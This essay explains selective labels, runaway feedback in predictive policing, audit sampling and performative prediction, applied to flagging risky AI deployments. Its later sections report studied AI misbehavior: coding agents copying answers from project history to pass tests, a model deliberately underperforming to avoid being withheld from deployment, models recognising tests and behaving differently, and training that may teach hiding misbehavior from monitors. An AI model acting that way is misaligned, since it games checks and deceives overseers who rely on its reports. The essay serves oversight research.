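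If neither condition holds, the team can calculate bounds on the unknown outcomes. Suppose reviewers let 30 of 100 flagged deployments launch and block the other 70, and 9 of the 30 misbehave. If all 100 had launched, anywhere from 9 to 79 would have misbehaved. That range is too wide to be very useful, so the team needs defensible assumptions to narrow it. If the blocked deployments are at least as risky as the launched ones, at least 21 of the 70 would have misbehaved, for a total of at least 30. If they are at most twice as risky, the total is at most 51.

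If the true risk is between 30% and 51%, a fix that is worthwhile above a 20% risk is justified. A block that is worthwhile only above 40% may not be, so the team should look for better evidence before making it permanent.

### Rerunning a blocked model

A developer can run a blocked model on recorded traffic and count its failures without exposing customers to them, whereas a court can't find out what a jailed defendant would have done. The method Williams and colleagues use to forecast a new model's behavior also works for this. To measure what a fix prevented, the developer replays conversations from the most similar deployment that did launch, first without the fix and then with it. If the model gives 40 bad replies per 100,000 without the fix and 20 with it, the fix prevents about half of them. Both runs use the same conversations and simulated tools, so some of the errors in the simulation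 should cancel out.

Some evidence suggests that such reruns can be accurate even for agents. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 on its internal coding sessions, the simulated misbehavior rates were close to the real ones, "just about, within error bars" in OpenAI's words. But OpenAI could make this comparison because GPT-5.4 was already in use, and a blocked model has no real sessions to compare against.

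Developers can check a forecast against real traffic only if they release the model. If they block every model with an alarming forecast, they will check only the reassuring forecasts. A simulation that greatly exaggerates some misbehavior could then lead them to block harmless models for years, and nobody would have the data to notice. Selective labels therefore affect the rerun as well as the original flag.

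The recorded traffic may also differ from what the blocked deployment would have received, because people adapt to what a model can do and would bring new requests to an agent with new tools. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden additions to what a model can do. Recorded traffic is least relevant to first-of-their-kind deployments, which a safety team has the most reason to flag.

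Tools are also hard to simulate. Unexpected tool failures, such as a service that stops responding, often cause agents to misbehave. OpenAI's simulator can reproduce such failures from the original session, but this helps less when the new model takes a different path from the old one. *Screen Before You Serve* lists delays, persistent state and side effects among the things that Nubank's stand-in tools don't test. An agent that repeats a transfer after a slow reply, and so pays twice, would look harmless in a simulation where every reply is instant.

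Graders may also miss deception in the rerun if a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal its intent, and Williams and colleagues expect that future models may reason less legibly. Reruns, like forecasts before release, miss very rare failures. They are therefore most informative about common, mild failures, which a developer could also have studied with a random release, and least informative about rare catastrophes, where a random release wasn't an option.

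OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't access private user conversations, but they can use a rougher version of the method by replaying the public WildChat conversations. Williams and colleagues checked forecasts from WildChat only against ChatGPT traffic, not against the work of agents. To use the method, a customer who disputes a block would also need access to the blocked model.

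Developers can make reruns more trustworthy by releasing some low-stakes flagged deployments at random and comparing the results. For example, a team might rerun 100 of these deployments before releasing them. If 30 misbehave in the rerun and 40 misbehave after release, the team can raise its risk estimates for the blocked deployments by a third. It should store these estimates separately from observed outcomes so that nobody later mistakes them for real failures. The correction assumes that reruns underestimate risk by the same proportion for low-stakes and dangerous deployments. That assumption is weakest for agents with powerful tools, which are hard to simulate and too risky to release at random.

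## Deciding where to look without a runaway feedback loop

Outcomes can also go unrecorded because nobody looked for them. A safety team that reads the logs of only some deployments will find misbehavior mainly in those deployments. If it uses those findings to decide which logs to read next, its early choices can seem justified whatever the true rates of misbehavior are. Researchers call this *runaway feedback* and have studied it most closely in police patrols.

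### Drug crime in Oakland

The best-known example involves PredPol, the software behind the Plainfield forecasts. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe its algorithm, which divides a city into squares 150 meters wide. It estimates the rate of crime in square $n$ at time $t$ as

$$\lambda_n(t)=\mu_n+\sum_{t_n^i<t}\theta\,\omega\,e^{-\omega(t-t_n^i)}.$$

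Here $\mu_n$ is the square's background rate, which the software estimates from the past 365 days of records. Each earlier crime, at time $t_n^i$, adds a temporary increase that fades at speed $\omega$, as aftershocks fade after an earthquake. One crime sets off $\theta$ further crimes on average. In the Los Angeles trial, the software recalculated all this every morning and gave officers the 20 squares with the highest rates.

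The formula doesn't include how much time police spent in each square, so the software can't distinguish a square with more crime from one where more officers were looking for it.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined what this algorithm would do with drug crime, which seldom has a victim to report it. To measure drug use without relying on police data, they took a synthetic population of Oakland, California, made up of imaginary residents who match the real ones demographically, and used a national health survey to estimate how many of them used illegal drugs. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. But in the police records for 2010, two largely poor and non-white areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

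Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. The imbalance was already in the records, so this result involves no feedback.

In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac added the feedback. They assumed police would find 20% more crime in each square the algorithm targeted, and they fed the extra crimes into the next day's forecast. The predicted rates in targeted squares moved further and further above those elsewhere.

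The 20% is an assumption, and the estimates place drug users at home, although some people use drugs elsewhere. Lum answered critics in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. About 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, which Lum considers more likely than dealing to occur near home. Lum also points out that the drift doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use, because it would occur even if the original records were accurate.

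### An urn model of patrols

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to one officer and two areas. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the area that matches its color. If the patrol discovers a crime, the officer adds another ball of that color, which makes a patrol of the same area more likely the next day.

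Suppose a patrol is equally likely to discover a crime in either area. The correct share for each is then 50%, but the urn doesn't tend toward it. In the long run, the share of red balls settles at a random value drawn from $\text{Beta}(n_A,n_B)$, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each color, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. A longer record makes the final share more predictable, but not more accurate. With 609 red balls and 379 black ones, the numbers of past incidents in the two Oakland areas with the most records, the share will probably settle between 59% and 65%.

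If the two areas have different crime rates, the expected additions to the urn are

$$\begin{pmatrix}\lambda_A&0\\0&\lambda_B\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows stand for the area the officer visits and the columns for the color of the new balls. Ensign and colleagues prove that the area with the higher rate eventually gets every patrol, however small the difference. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, all patrols end up in B, although B has only 52% of the crime.

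Ensign and colleagues want patrols in proportion to crime. A police chief who only wanted to discover as many crimes as possible would send everyone to B anyway. But that chief also has reason to worry, because once patrols stop visiting A, they won't discover a rise in crime there.

The urn may take a very long time to approach the limit the theorem describes. The number of red balls grows roughly as the number of black balls raised to the power $\lambda_A/\lambda_B$. From an equal start, B's share of patrols would reach 90% only after the number of black balls had grown by a factor of about 30 billion. When rates are this similar, the imbalance in the starting record matters far more in practice than the drift. Larger differences in rates speed up the drift, and so does discarding old records, because new ones then make up more of the total.

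In their Oakland simulation, Ensign and colleagues removed each ball with a probability of 1% a day to imitate PredPol's limited memory. They used Lum and Isaac's data to set the true rates at 3.69 drug incidents a day in the area with the most records and 2.82 in the second. The first area should have received 56.7% of patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share went to 100%.

With PredPol's own algorithm in place of the urn, the patrol shares fluctuated wildly from run to run over a simulated year and didn't settle at the correct value. A real forecasting system may therefore produce erratic patrols instead of steadily concentrating them in one area.

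### Adding reports from residents

So far the only records are *discovered incidents*, which someone found because a forecast sent them to look. Police also receive *reported incidents*, which come in from residents wherever the officer happens to be. Let $d_A$ and $d_B$ be the rates at which patrols discover crime, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ the rates at which residents report it. Let $w_d$ and $w_r$ be the weights on the two kinds of record, which add up to 1. The expected additions are now

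$$\begin{pmatrix}w_dd_A+w_rr_A&w_rr_B\\w_rr_A&w_dd_B+w_rr_B\end{pmatrix}.$$

Call the area with the higher discovery rate B, and let $\Delta=w_d(d_B-d_A)$ and $R=w_r(r_A+r_B)$. Area A's share of patrols then tends toward

$$x^*=\nu-\sqrt{\nu^2-\frac{w_rr_A}{\Delta}},\qquad \nu=\frac12+\frac{R}{2\Delta}.$$

The next table applies this formula to the two Oakland areas, on the assumption that discoveries and reports both match the true rates.

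| Weight on reported incidents | Patrols sent to the area with more crime |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 97% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 56.7% (correct) |

Ensign and colleagues emphasize that reports reduce the error but can't remove it while uncorrected discoveries still count. With equal weights, though, the error is only about three percentage points. Reports protect strongly against runaway feedback when they are accurate.

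### Correcting for how often someone searched

Ensign and colleagues propose changing the records and leaving the forecasting software alone. If officers go to area A 90% of the time and area B 10% of the time, they will discover nine times as much crime in A even when the two areas are identical. To correct for this, the police would discard each discovery in A with a probability of 90% and each discovery in B with a probability of 10%.

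If the officer visits A with probability $p$, the chance of adding a new record for A on a given day is $p\lambda_A(1-p)$. For B it is $(1-p)\lambda_B\,p$. Both contain the factor $p(1-p)$, so new records are added in the ratio $\lambda_A:\lambda_B$ whatever the value of $p$.

With a 90/10 split and equal rates, this rule discards 82% of all discoveries. A developer can keep them all by weighting each discovery by one divided by the probability that someone searched there. Survey statisticians call this *Horvitz–Thompson weighting*, after a 1952 paper by Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson. The same weighting lets a few flagged deployments, released at random, represent all the flagged ones. Reported incidents don't need this correction, because the search didn't produce them.

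In the simulations, the repaired urn appeared to settle at the correct 56.7%. With repaired records, PredPol's forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct share.

As with random releases, the correction works only if the developer chooses where to search at least partly at random, records the odds, and gives every place some chance of being searched.

A search must also be equally effective everywhere. If officers notice 80% of the crime in one area and 40% in another, the weighted counts will differ by a factor of two even when the true rates are the same. The searches also must not change the rates, as patrols do if they deter crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their repair may fail if discoveries and reports don't track the true rates.

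### Crimes that victims report

PredPol's developers have a good reply to the Oakland simulations. The company has said it uses neither drug offenses nor arrests, and in Los Angeles the software forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report to the police. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), about 80% of the crimes that reach the police come from victims or witnesses, and only about 6% from officers on the scene. If the urn model gave officers' discoveries a weight of 6%, it would send about 57% of patrols to the Oakland area with more crime, almost exactly the correct share.

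Patrols may also produce few records. In a field experiment in Pittsburgh, 20,000 patrols led to only four arrests, according to Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), which describes the experiment, argues that police presence affects whether the offenses it studied are recorded less than it does for other crimes.

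The most direct evidence on arrests comes from Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*. They used a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police, where a lottery decided each day whether officers received a map from PredPol's algorithm or one from a human analyst. The racial mix of people arrested was about the same on both kinds of day ($p=0.70$), and so was the mix within the marked squares ($p=0.40$). The number of arrests within the squares was a different matter:

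| Division | Arrests, analyst's squares | Arrests, algorithm's squares | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Arrests roughly doubled in the squares the algorithm chose, but those squares also had more reported crime. Arrests per crime stayed about the same in two divisions and fell in the third.

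This is fairly good evidence that the algorithm didn't make the racial mix of arrests much worse than analysts did. It doesn't show that either mix was fair, which Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. The arrest numbers are also small. In Southwest, for example, police arrested only six white people in the squares under each condition.

The trial couldn't test for runaway feedback through arrests either, because the forecasts didn't use arrests. If they had, the algorithm's squares would have gained about twice as many new records as the analysts' squares. Brantingham and colleagues warn that pessimism may be warranted for a system that forecasts either arrests or crimes that police have discretion over.

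The Markup (2021) points out that PredPol's founders did this research. Its own analysis covered 5.9 million of the software's predictions for 38 American cities and counties. In the 11 places where police departments supplied arrest records, the arrest rate in predicted areas was the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. That is some evidence against a strong feedback loop, but almost no department supplied records of what officers did with the predictions, and officers may have ignored them. The predictions were still concentrated in neighborhoods with more Black, Latino and poor residents, in line with existing arrest patterns.

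### When victims report at different rates

Crime reports can be skewed even when patrols don't influence them. In a survey of about 10,000 Bogotá residents, the share of crime victims who said they had told the police ranged from 13% to 33% across districts. Akpinar and colleagues used these figures to simulate six years of crime, trained a model similar to PredPol's on only the reported crimes, and had it pick 50 hot spots a day.

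Usaquén had the highest victimization rate of any district and the lowest reporting rate. The model picked only a fifth as many hot spots there as it should have. It picked 26% too many in Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported the crime. A square in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much real crime as one in Kennedy before the model would pick it. A simple moving average of past crimes had much the same problem, so the errors came mainly from the data.

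The simulation includes no patrols, so this distortion isn't a feedback loop and doesn't grow, but collecting more reports won't remove it. Akpinar and colleagues tried dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots in many districts closer to the truth, but the model still often picked the wrong squares, because a district's average reporting rate doesn't show where in the district crimes went unreported. Fixing this error would require separate surveys in hundreds of small areas.

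*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) offers an easier check, which compares each area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas. It can identify places where the records look odd, but the paper warns that it does not estimate how much crime is missing from them.

Simple hot-spot maps of crime can also concentrate patrols through feedback, as *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) found by simulating 300 days of patrols in Baltimore under eight sets of conditions. PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight cases and divided patrols most evenly between Black and white neighborhoods in five, although the researchers concluded that PredPol's bias grew faster. In some cases, the loop sent too many officers to white neighborhoods.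 A developer therefore can't avoid runaway feedback just by replacing a complicated score with a simple count, or assume in advance which group will suffer.

### Audits of two classes of AI deployments

The arithmetic of searching applies to AI systems too, although these crime figures don't. Suppose a developer has 1,000 coding agents and 1,000 tutors, and 20 of each (2%) misbehave. The safety team audits a random 90% of the coding agents and a random 10% of the tutors. If an audit always detects misbehavior when it is present, the team will find about 18 misbehaving coding agents and 2 misbehaving tutors.

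Someone who compares those totals will think coding agents are nine times as dangerous. If the team divides next year's audits in proportion to this year's findings, it will again send 90% of them to coding agents, and will again find about 18 and 2. The records will look perfectly consistent year after year. Weighting by the probability of an audit corrects the mistake:

$$\frac{18}{0.9}=20,\qquad\frac{2}{0.1}=20.$$

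That calculation uses the average result, and a single year's audits of the tutors could easily turn out differently:

| Bad tutors found | Estimated total | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12% |
| 1 | 10 | 27% |
| 2 | 20 | 29% |
| 3 | 30 | 19% |
| 4 | 40 | 9% |
| 5 or more | 50 or more | 4% |

In about one year in eight, the tutors would look perfectly safe, and in about one year in eight they would look at least twice as bad as they are. If $M$ deployments in a class misbehave and each has a probability $\pi$ of an audit, the standard error of the weighted estimate is about

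$$\sqrt{\frac{M(1-\pi)}{\pi}}.$$

This gives 1.5 for the coding agents and 13.4 for the tutors. Weighting removes the bias, but it can't recover the information the missing audits would have provided.

Finding zero bad tutors is the most dangerous result, because the team may then stop auditing and have no way to discover its mistake. Small tests often produce zeros. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), most of the 14 coding-agent setups had no runs out of 12 in which they took a shortcut and reported the job as done. If the runs are independent, a setup with that result could still have a true rate of up to about 22%.

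### How many audits to choose at random

The US Internal Revenue Service has long dealt with this problem. It chooses most of the returns it audits because they look suspicious, but it also audits about 15,000 a year at random within groups defined by income and tax credits. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), the agency uses only the random audits to train its main risk score and to estimate how much tax people underreport. The results of targeted audits therefore can't reinforce the score that selected them.

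An AI developer could copy this arrangement by reserving some audits in each class for deployments chosen at random. The table shows the effect of different reserves in a class of 1,000 deployments where 20 misbehave.

| Random audits in the class | Chance of finding none | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% | 19 |
| 100 | 12% | 13 |
| 140 | 5% | 11 |
| 200 | 1% | 9 |
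| 430 | Almost zero | 5 |

About 140 random audits of a class are enough to give warning that it isn't safe, but the team needs about 430 to measure its rate to within one percentage point. If the team has 1,000 audits in total, reserving 140 for each of the two classes leaves 720 for targeted work, while reserving 430 for each leaves only 140. A sensible team would start with the smaller reserve and enlarge it in any class where the random audits find more problems than it expected.

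Rarer misbehavior requires reserving many more audits for random selection. If 1 in 1,000 deployments in a large class misbehaves, the team needs about 3,000 random audits for a 95% chance of finding at least one, by the rule of three. Human reviewers can't read that many long logs every month, so an automated grader would have to read most of them.

Training a score only on random audits also wastes evidence. Auditing two reserves of 140 would find fewer than six bad deployments in total, hardly enough to train a score. Henderson and colleagues looked for ways to use targeted audits as well, and tested them on random tax audits from 2006 to 2014. One method picks a fraction of its audits at random and the rest by highest predicted risk, then uses a model to estimate underreporting in the returns it doesn't audit. A little random selection greatly reduced the bias in that estimate, but it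 took a lot to eliminate the bias.

Their own method, *adaptive bin sampling*, sorts returns into bands of predicted risk and draws more of them from the riskier bands. Because the agency would know every return's chance of selection, it could use Horvitz–Thompson weighting to get an unbiased estimate. The method found about as much unpaid tax as the alternatives, but its estimates varied more from sample to sample.

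A developer that uses this method should set a minimum audit probability for every deployment. If a deployment with a 1% chance of being audited is audited and found to be bad, it counts as 100 bad deployments and can dominate the estimate. With a minimum of 10%, no deployment can count as more than 10.

The random audits also have to be comparable with the targeted ones. The tax agency's random audits check almost every line of a return, while its targeted audits usually examine specific issues. If a developer's reviewers read some logs closely and skim others, their results won't be comparable either, and the weights can't correct for that. Critics complain that random tax audits burden people who have done nothing wrong. Reading the logs of a well-behaved deployment burdens its customers less, although it may intrude on their privacy.

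Researchers sometimes have a good reason to make audit probabilities unequal and no need to correct for it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) draws 100 coding sessions from a pool of 716 by taking turns among software projects, because about 30 of a random 100 would have come from one project. The resulting sample covers a wider variety of situations, and the comparison between models is fair because every model runs on the same sessions. To estimate the rate of misbehavior across the whole pool, however, researchers would have to give more weight to sessions from the dominant project.

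### Which AI incidents come from reports

Accurate reports nearly eliminated the loop in the urn, so a developer should know which of its records are reports.

| Source of incidents | Kind | What can skew it |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and staged tests | Discovered | Which deployments the team examines |
| Automated monitors | Discovered | Which traffic and behaviors they cover |
| Customer complaints | Reported | Who notices a problem and complains |
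| Public incident databases | Reported | What people think is worth submitting |
| Logs that users publish | Closest to reported | Who chooses to publish |

A monitor that reads all traffic can't miss a deployment because of an earlier forecast, though it can still miss some kinds of misbehavior. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reads nearly all of their traffic. The number of incidents found also depends on how hard people look, as developers' searches after the Hugging Face attack showed.

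Published logs have the opposite weakness. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) collected 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 projects, all of which developers had posted publicly or agreed to share, so no company's forecast determined which sessions were available. But banks and hospitals rarely publish their logs, and a developer who used only these sessions would learn little about those institutions.

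Ordinary user behavior can indicate a problem even when nobody files a complaint. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026), users repeated their request in their next message 51.5% of the time after the agent failed and 12.6% after it succeeded. The study's checks flagged 55 of 107 sessions, but the check that examined how the agent carried out its work flagged only 6 of them, so a team relying on that check alone would have missed 89% of the flagged sessions. The sample is small, and many of these problems were probably ordinary failures, but a developer can easily track repeated requests in every deployment.

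But users can't report failures they don't notice. A bank customer will usually spot a missing payment, while a pupil may never realize that an AI tutor invented a fact. If users report a third of failures in one class of deployments and an eighth in another, the first class will look almost three times as bad even if both fail equally often. A developer could estimate these reporting rates by having people review a random sample of sessions in each class and checking how many of the failures users had reported. As in Bogotá, this correction would help compare classes but wouldn't identify the bad deployments within them.

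It also makes sense to store discovered and reported incidents separately, with the audit probability attached to each discovery, because nobody can apply the right weights to a combined count.

### Finding misbehavior that nobody has listed

A feedback loop can also form around which kinds of misbehavior a team looks for. *Wink* compared sessions from production traffic with a list of known categories, such as repeating the same step, and flagged 29.2% of the sessions. A team that works this way will keep collecting examples of the behaviors on its list and none of the others. Auditing every deployment against the same list wouldn't help, because the probability of finding an unlisted behavior would still be close to zero.

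In an example from *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026), some agents taking a coding test looked up the correct answer in the project's stored history. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of these lookups, it described it as a routine step. It recognized the problem only after they gave it a report that explained the trick.

Their tool, Hodoscope, searches without a list. It breaks each agent's work into single actions and has a language model summarize each one, leaving out details specific to the task. It then places similar summaries close together on a map and highlights regions where one group of agents has many more actions than the others. A person reads a few examples from each region and decides whether anything is wrong.

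This approach found a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite deleted code. The original code was still in the project's history, and some agents had copied it. After the test's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read, on average, before reaching the first clear case of cheating:

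| Test | With Hodoscope | Reading at random |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| iQuest on SWE-bench | 3 | 29 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 |

These savings are impressive, but in each test the researchers already knew which group was cheating when they made the measurement, and cheating was fairly common. The tool also depends on differences between groups, so if every model misbehaves in the same way, no region of the map will stand out. Even when behavior does differ, it may be harmless, so a person still has to judge it.

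Hodoscope's findings can't provide a base rate, because it deliberately shows reviewers the most unusual actions. Once it has revealed a new behavior, the team should define it, add it to the grader's list, and count cases in a fresh random sample. *TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests from 252,557 real agent sessions, similarly separates discovery from testing. It uses 10,000 sessions from each of two settings to discover behaviors, and excludes those sessions from the tests. A developer could divide its random reserve the same way, using some audits to look for new kinds of misbehavior and the rest to measure how common they are.

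## Keeping a predictor valid when the flagged systems change

Random audits can repair an incomplete or skewed record, but they can't keep a predictor valid once the recorded systems change. Suppose perfect audits show that 20 of 1,000 AI tutors invent facts, and the developer trains its next model not to. Last year's record is still accurate, but it describes a model that is no longer in use.

In this example, the flag changed the system by prompting the developer to train the behavior away. Such training sometimes works only in situations that resemble the developer's tests. Models can also learn to recognize tests and behave differently in them. Published accounts of misbehavior also become part of the text later models learn from.

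### Forecasts that change the outcome

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that statistics and economic theory alone could not forecast the economy, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in the 1950s. Let $\hat y$ be a published forecast between 0 and 1, and $R(\hat y)$ the outcome after people respond to it. If the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast satisfies $R(\hat y)=\hat y$, so it comes true despite the response.

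Juan Perdomo and colleagues extended the idea to machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let $\theta$ stand for a predictor's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. Standard machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues write the distribution as $\mathcal D(\theta)$, because it depends on which predictor is in use. Developers then train the next predictor on data that the current one helped to produce:

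$$\theta_{k+1}=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_k)}\,\ell(\theta;z).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, which measures how badly the predictor fits a case $z$. A predictor is *stable* if retraining it on the data that result from its use gives the same predictor.

Repeated retraining is certain to reach a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is the most the data can shift per unit of change in $\theta$. The loss must be $\gamma$-strongly convex, meaning it curves upward by at least $\gamma$, so one value of $\theta$ is clearly best. It must also be $\beta$-smooth, meaning its slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of change in the data. Each retraining then multiplies the largest possible distance from the stable point by $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$.

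A developer that issues an annual risk score for a class of deployments can check this with invented numbers. Without safety work, 12% of the deployments would misbehave. The developer does safety work in proportion to the score, and each percentage point of the score lowers the actual rate by $c$ points. If the loss is the squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal and $\varepsilon=c$, so the condition is $c<1$. The developer starts with a score of 12% and each year replaces it with the rate it has just observed:

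| Year | Score if $c=0.5$ | Score if $c=0.9$ | Score if $c=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 6% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 3 | 9% | 10.9% | 12% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 2.2% | 0% |
| 5 | 8.3% | 10% | 12% |
| Stable score | 8% | 6.3% | 5.5% (never reached) |

An annual score settles if a change in the score causes a smaller change in the next year's misbehavior, but this may take far too long. With $c=0.9$, the error needs 22 years to shrink tenfold. With $c=1.2$, the developer alternates forever between heavy precautions in years when no deployments misbehave and no precautions in years when 12% do. Moving the score only halfway toward each new rate would help. The third column would then run 12%, 6%, 5.4% and stay near 5.5%.

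*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining may never settle if any of the three conditions fails, so the guarantee doesn't cover most neural networks, whose loss is generally not convex. The basic theory also assumes that the same predictor always produces the same data, but AI companies replace their models every few months. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) allows for such outside changes. These changes make the condition easier to meet, because the predictor influences less of the data, but they also move the stable point. If a new model would misbehave in 30% of deployments without safety work, the stable score in the first column rises from 8% to 20%.

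### Why a stable predictor can be a bad one

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data that a stable predictor produces never contradict it. Suppose a coding agent that scores below 10% keeps its normal permissions and evades a check in 4% of sessions. If it scores above 10%, the developer adds many new rules, and the agent, which now has more rules to break, evades a check in 15% of sessions. Scores of 4% and 15% will both be accurate. A team that starts with the higher score will see its forecast confirmed every year and have no reason to suspect that its own restrictions cause most of the problem.

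That example has two stable points because the response jumps at 10%, which violates the sensitivity condition. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a good predictor. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases whose only stable point has the highest loss of any predictor, when each predictor is judged on the data it produces. Some of these cases satisfy $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, so retraining would reliably lead there. However, Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable predictor is close to the best one if the loss also changes only gradually with the data and the predictor has little influence on the data.

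*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that accurate prediction is always possible, however strongly predictions influence the data, but that these predictions are often undesirable. A developer therefore can't judge a flagging program by the accuracy of its flags. The team in the example would have to remove the extra rules from some agents to find out whether a score of 4% was possible.

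### Training against the test

Developers collect flagged cases, turn them into a test, and train the model until it passes. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, warn that if a model behaves well only when it believes it is being checked, each round of catching misbehavior and training on it may favor models that are better at telling when they are being checked. More generally, training against a monitor can teach a model to hide misbehavior rather than stop it.

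Some researchers use the word *metagaming* for reasoning about how someone grades or oversees a task when the task doesn't mention it. They followed OpenAI's o3, by now an old model, through a stage of training that aimed only at capabilities. On alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the broader rise in metagaming, because metagaming also rose in a test where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length.

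OpenAI then gave the model its safety training, which had opposite effects in two of the tests. In one, the model records measurements above a permitted limit and is under pressure to falsify the log. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2% of runs to 0.7%, and metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%. In the other, the model learns that a high score on a quiz will prevent its deployment. Misaligned actions, including deliberate underperformance, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, and metagaming from 23.5% to 54.5%.

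The log test result may be as good as it looks, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the model learned to act well for good reasons or only learned not to write down its metagaming. If a predictor that relies on written reasoning has learned from old transcripts to treat mentions of graders and hidden checks as signs of trouble, it will rate a model that has stopped writing such things as safe, whichever explanation is right.

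### Models that recognize tests

Most standard tests are very easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues gave complete records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classed 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of the traffic in their deployment simulation, which replays real conversations. The clues in its reasoning were obvious ones, such as exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called solution.py. In many of the real conversations it classed as tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

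Williams and colleagues also measured how often GPT-5.2's own reasoning showed awareness of a test while it worked:

| Measure | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Tests for scheming | Tests for cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls it a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Model's reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

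This is strong evidence that replayed conversations give a model far fewer clues than handwritten tests do. However, the simulation had favorable conditions because GPT-5.2 was continuing ordinary chats that it had begun itself. An agent with simulated tools may find more reasons for suspicion. The first row also measures an ability that a model may not use unprompted. For example, the separate copy recognized nearly every record from a standard coding test, but GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment test while doing that work.

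Newer models show more awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects the figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activations, and had a judge score each audit transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that awareness of a test is connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Reading only the model's written reasoning would miss some of this awareness, since Anthropic reported in its June system card for the earlier Mythos 5 that the model did not always voice it.

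The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This is compatible with the 43% figure, because a model can consider the possibility without letting it change a decision. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they expected.

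A forecaster can't work out from any of these percentages how far to adjust a test result. As cheema complains, Anthropic's system card gives almost no estimate of how much awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behavior, or in which direction.

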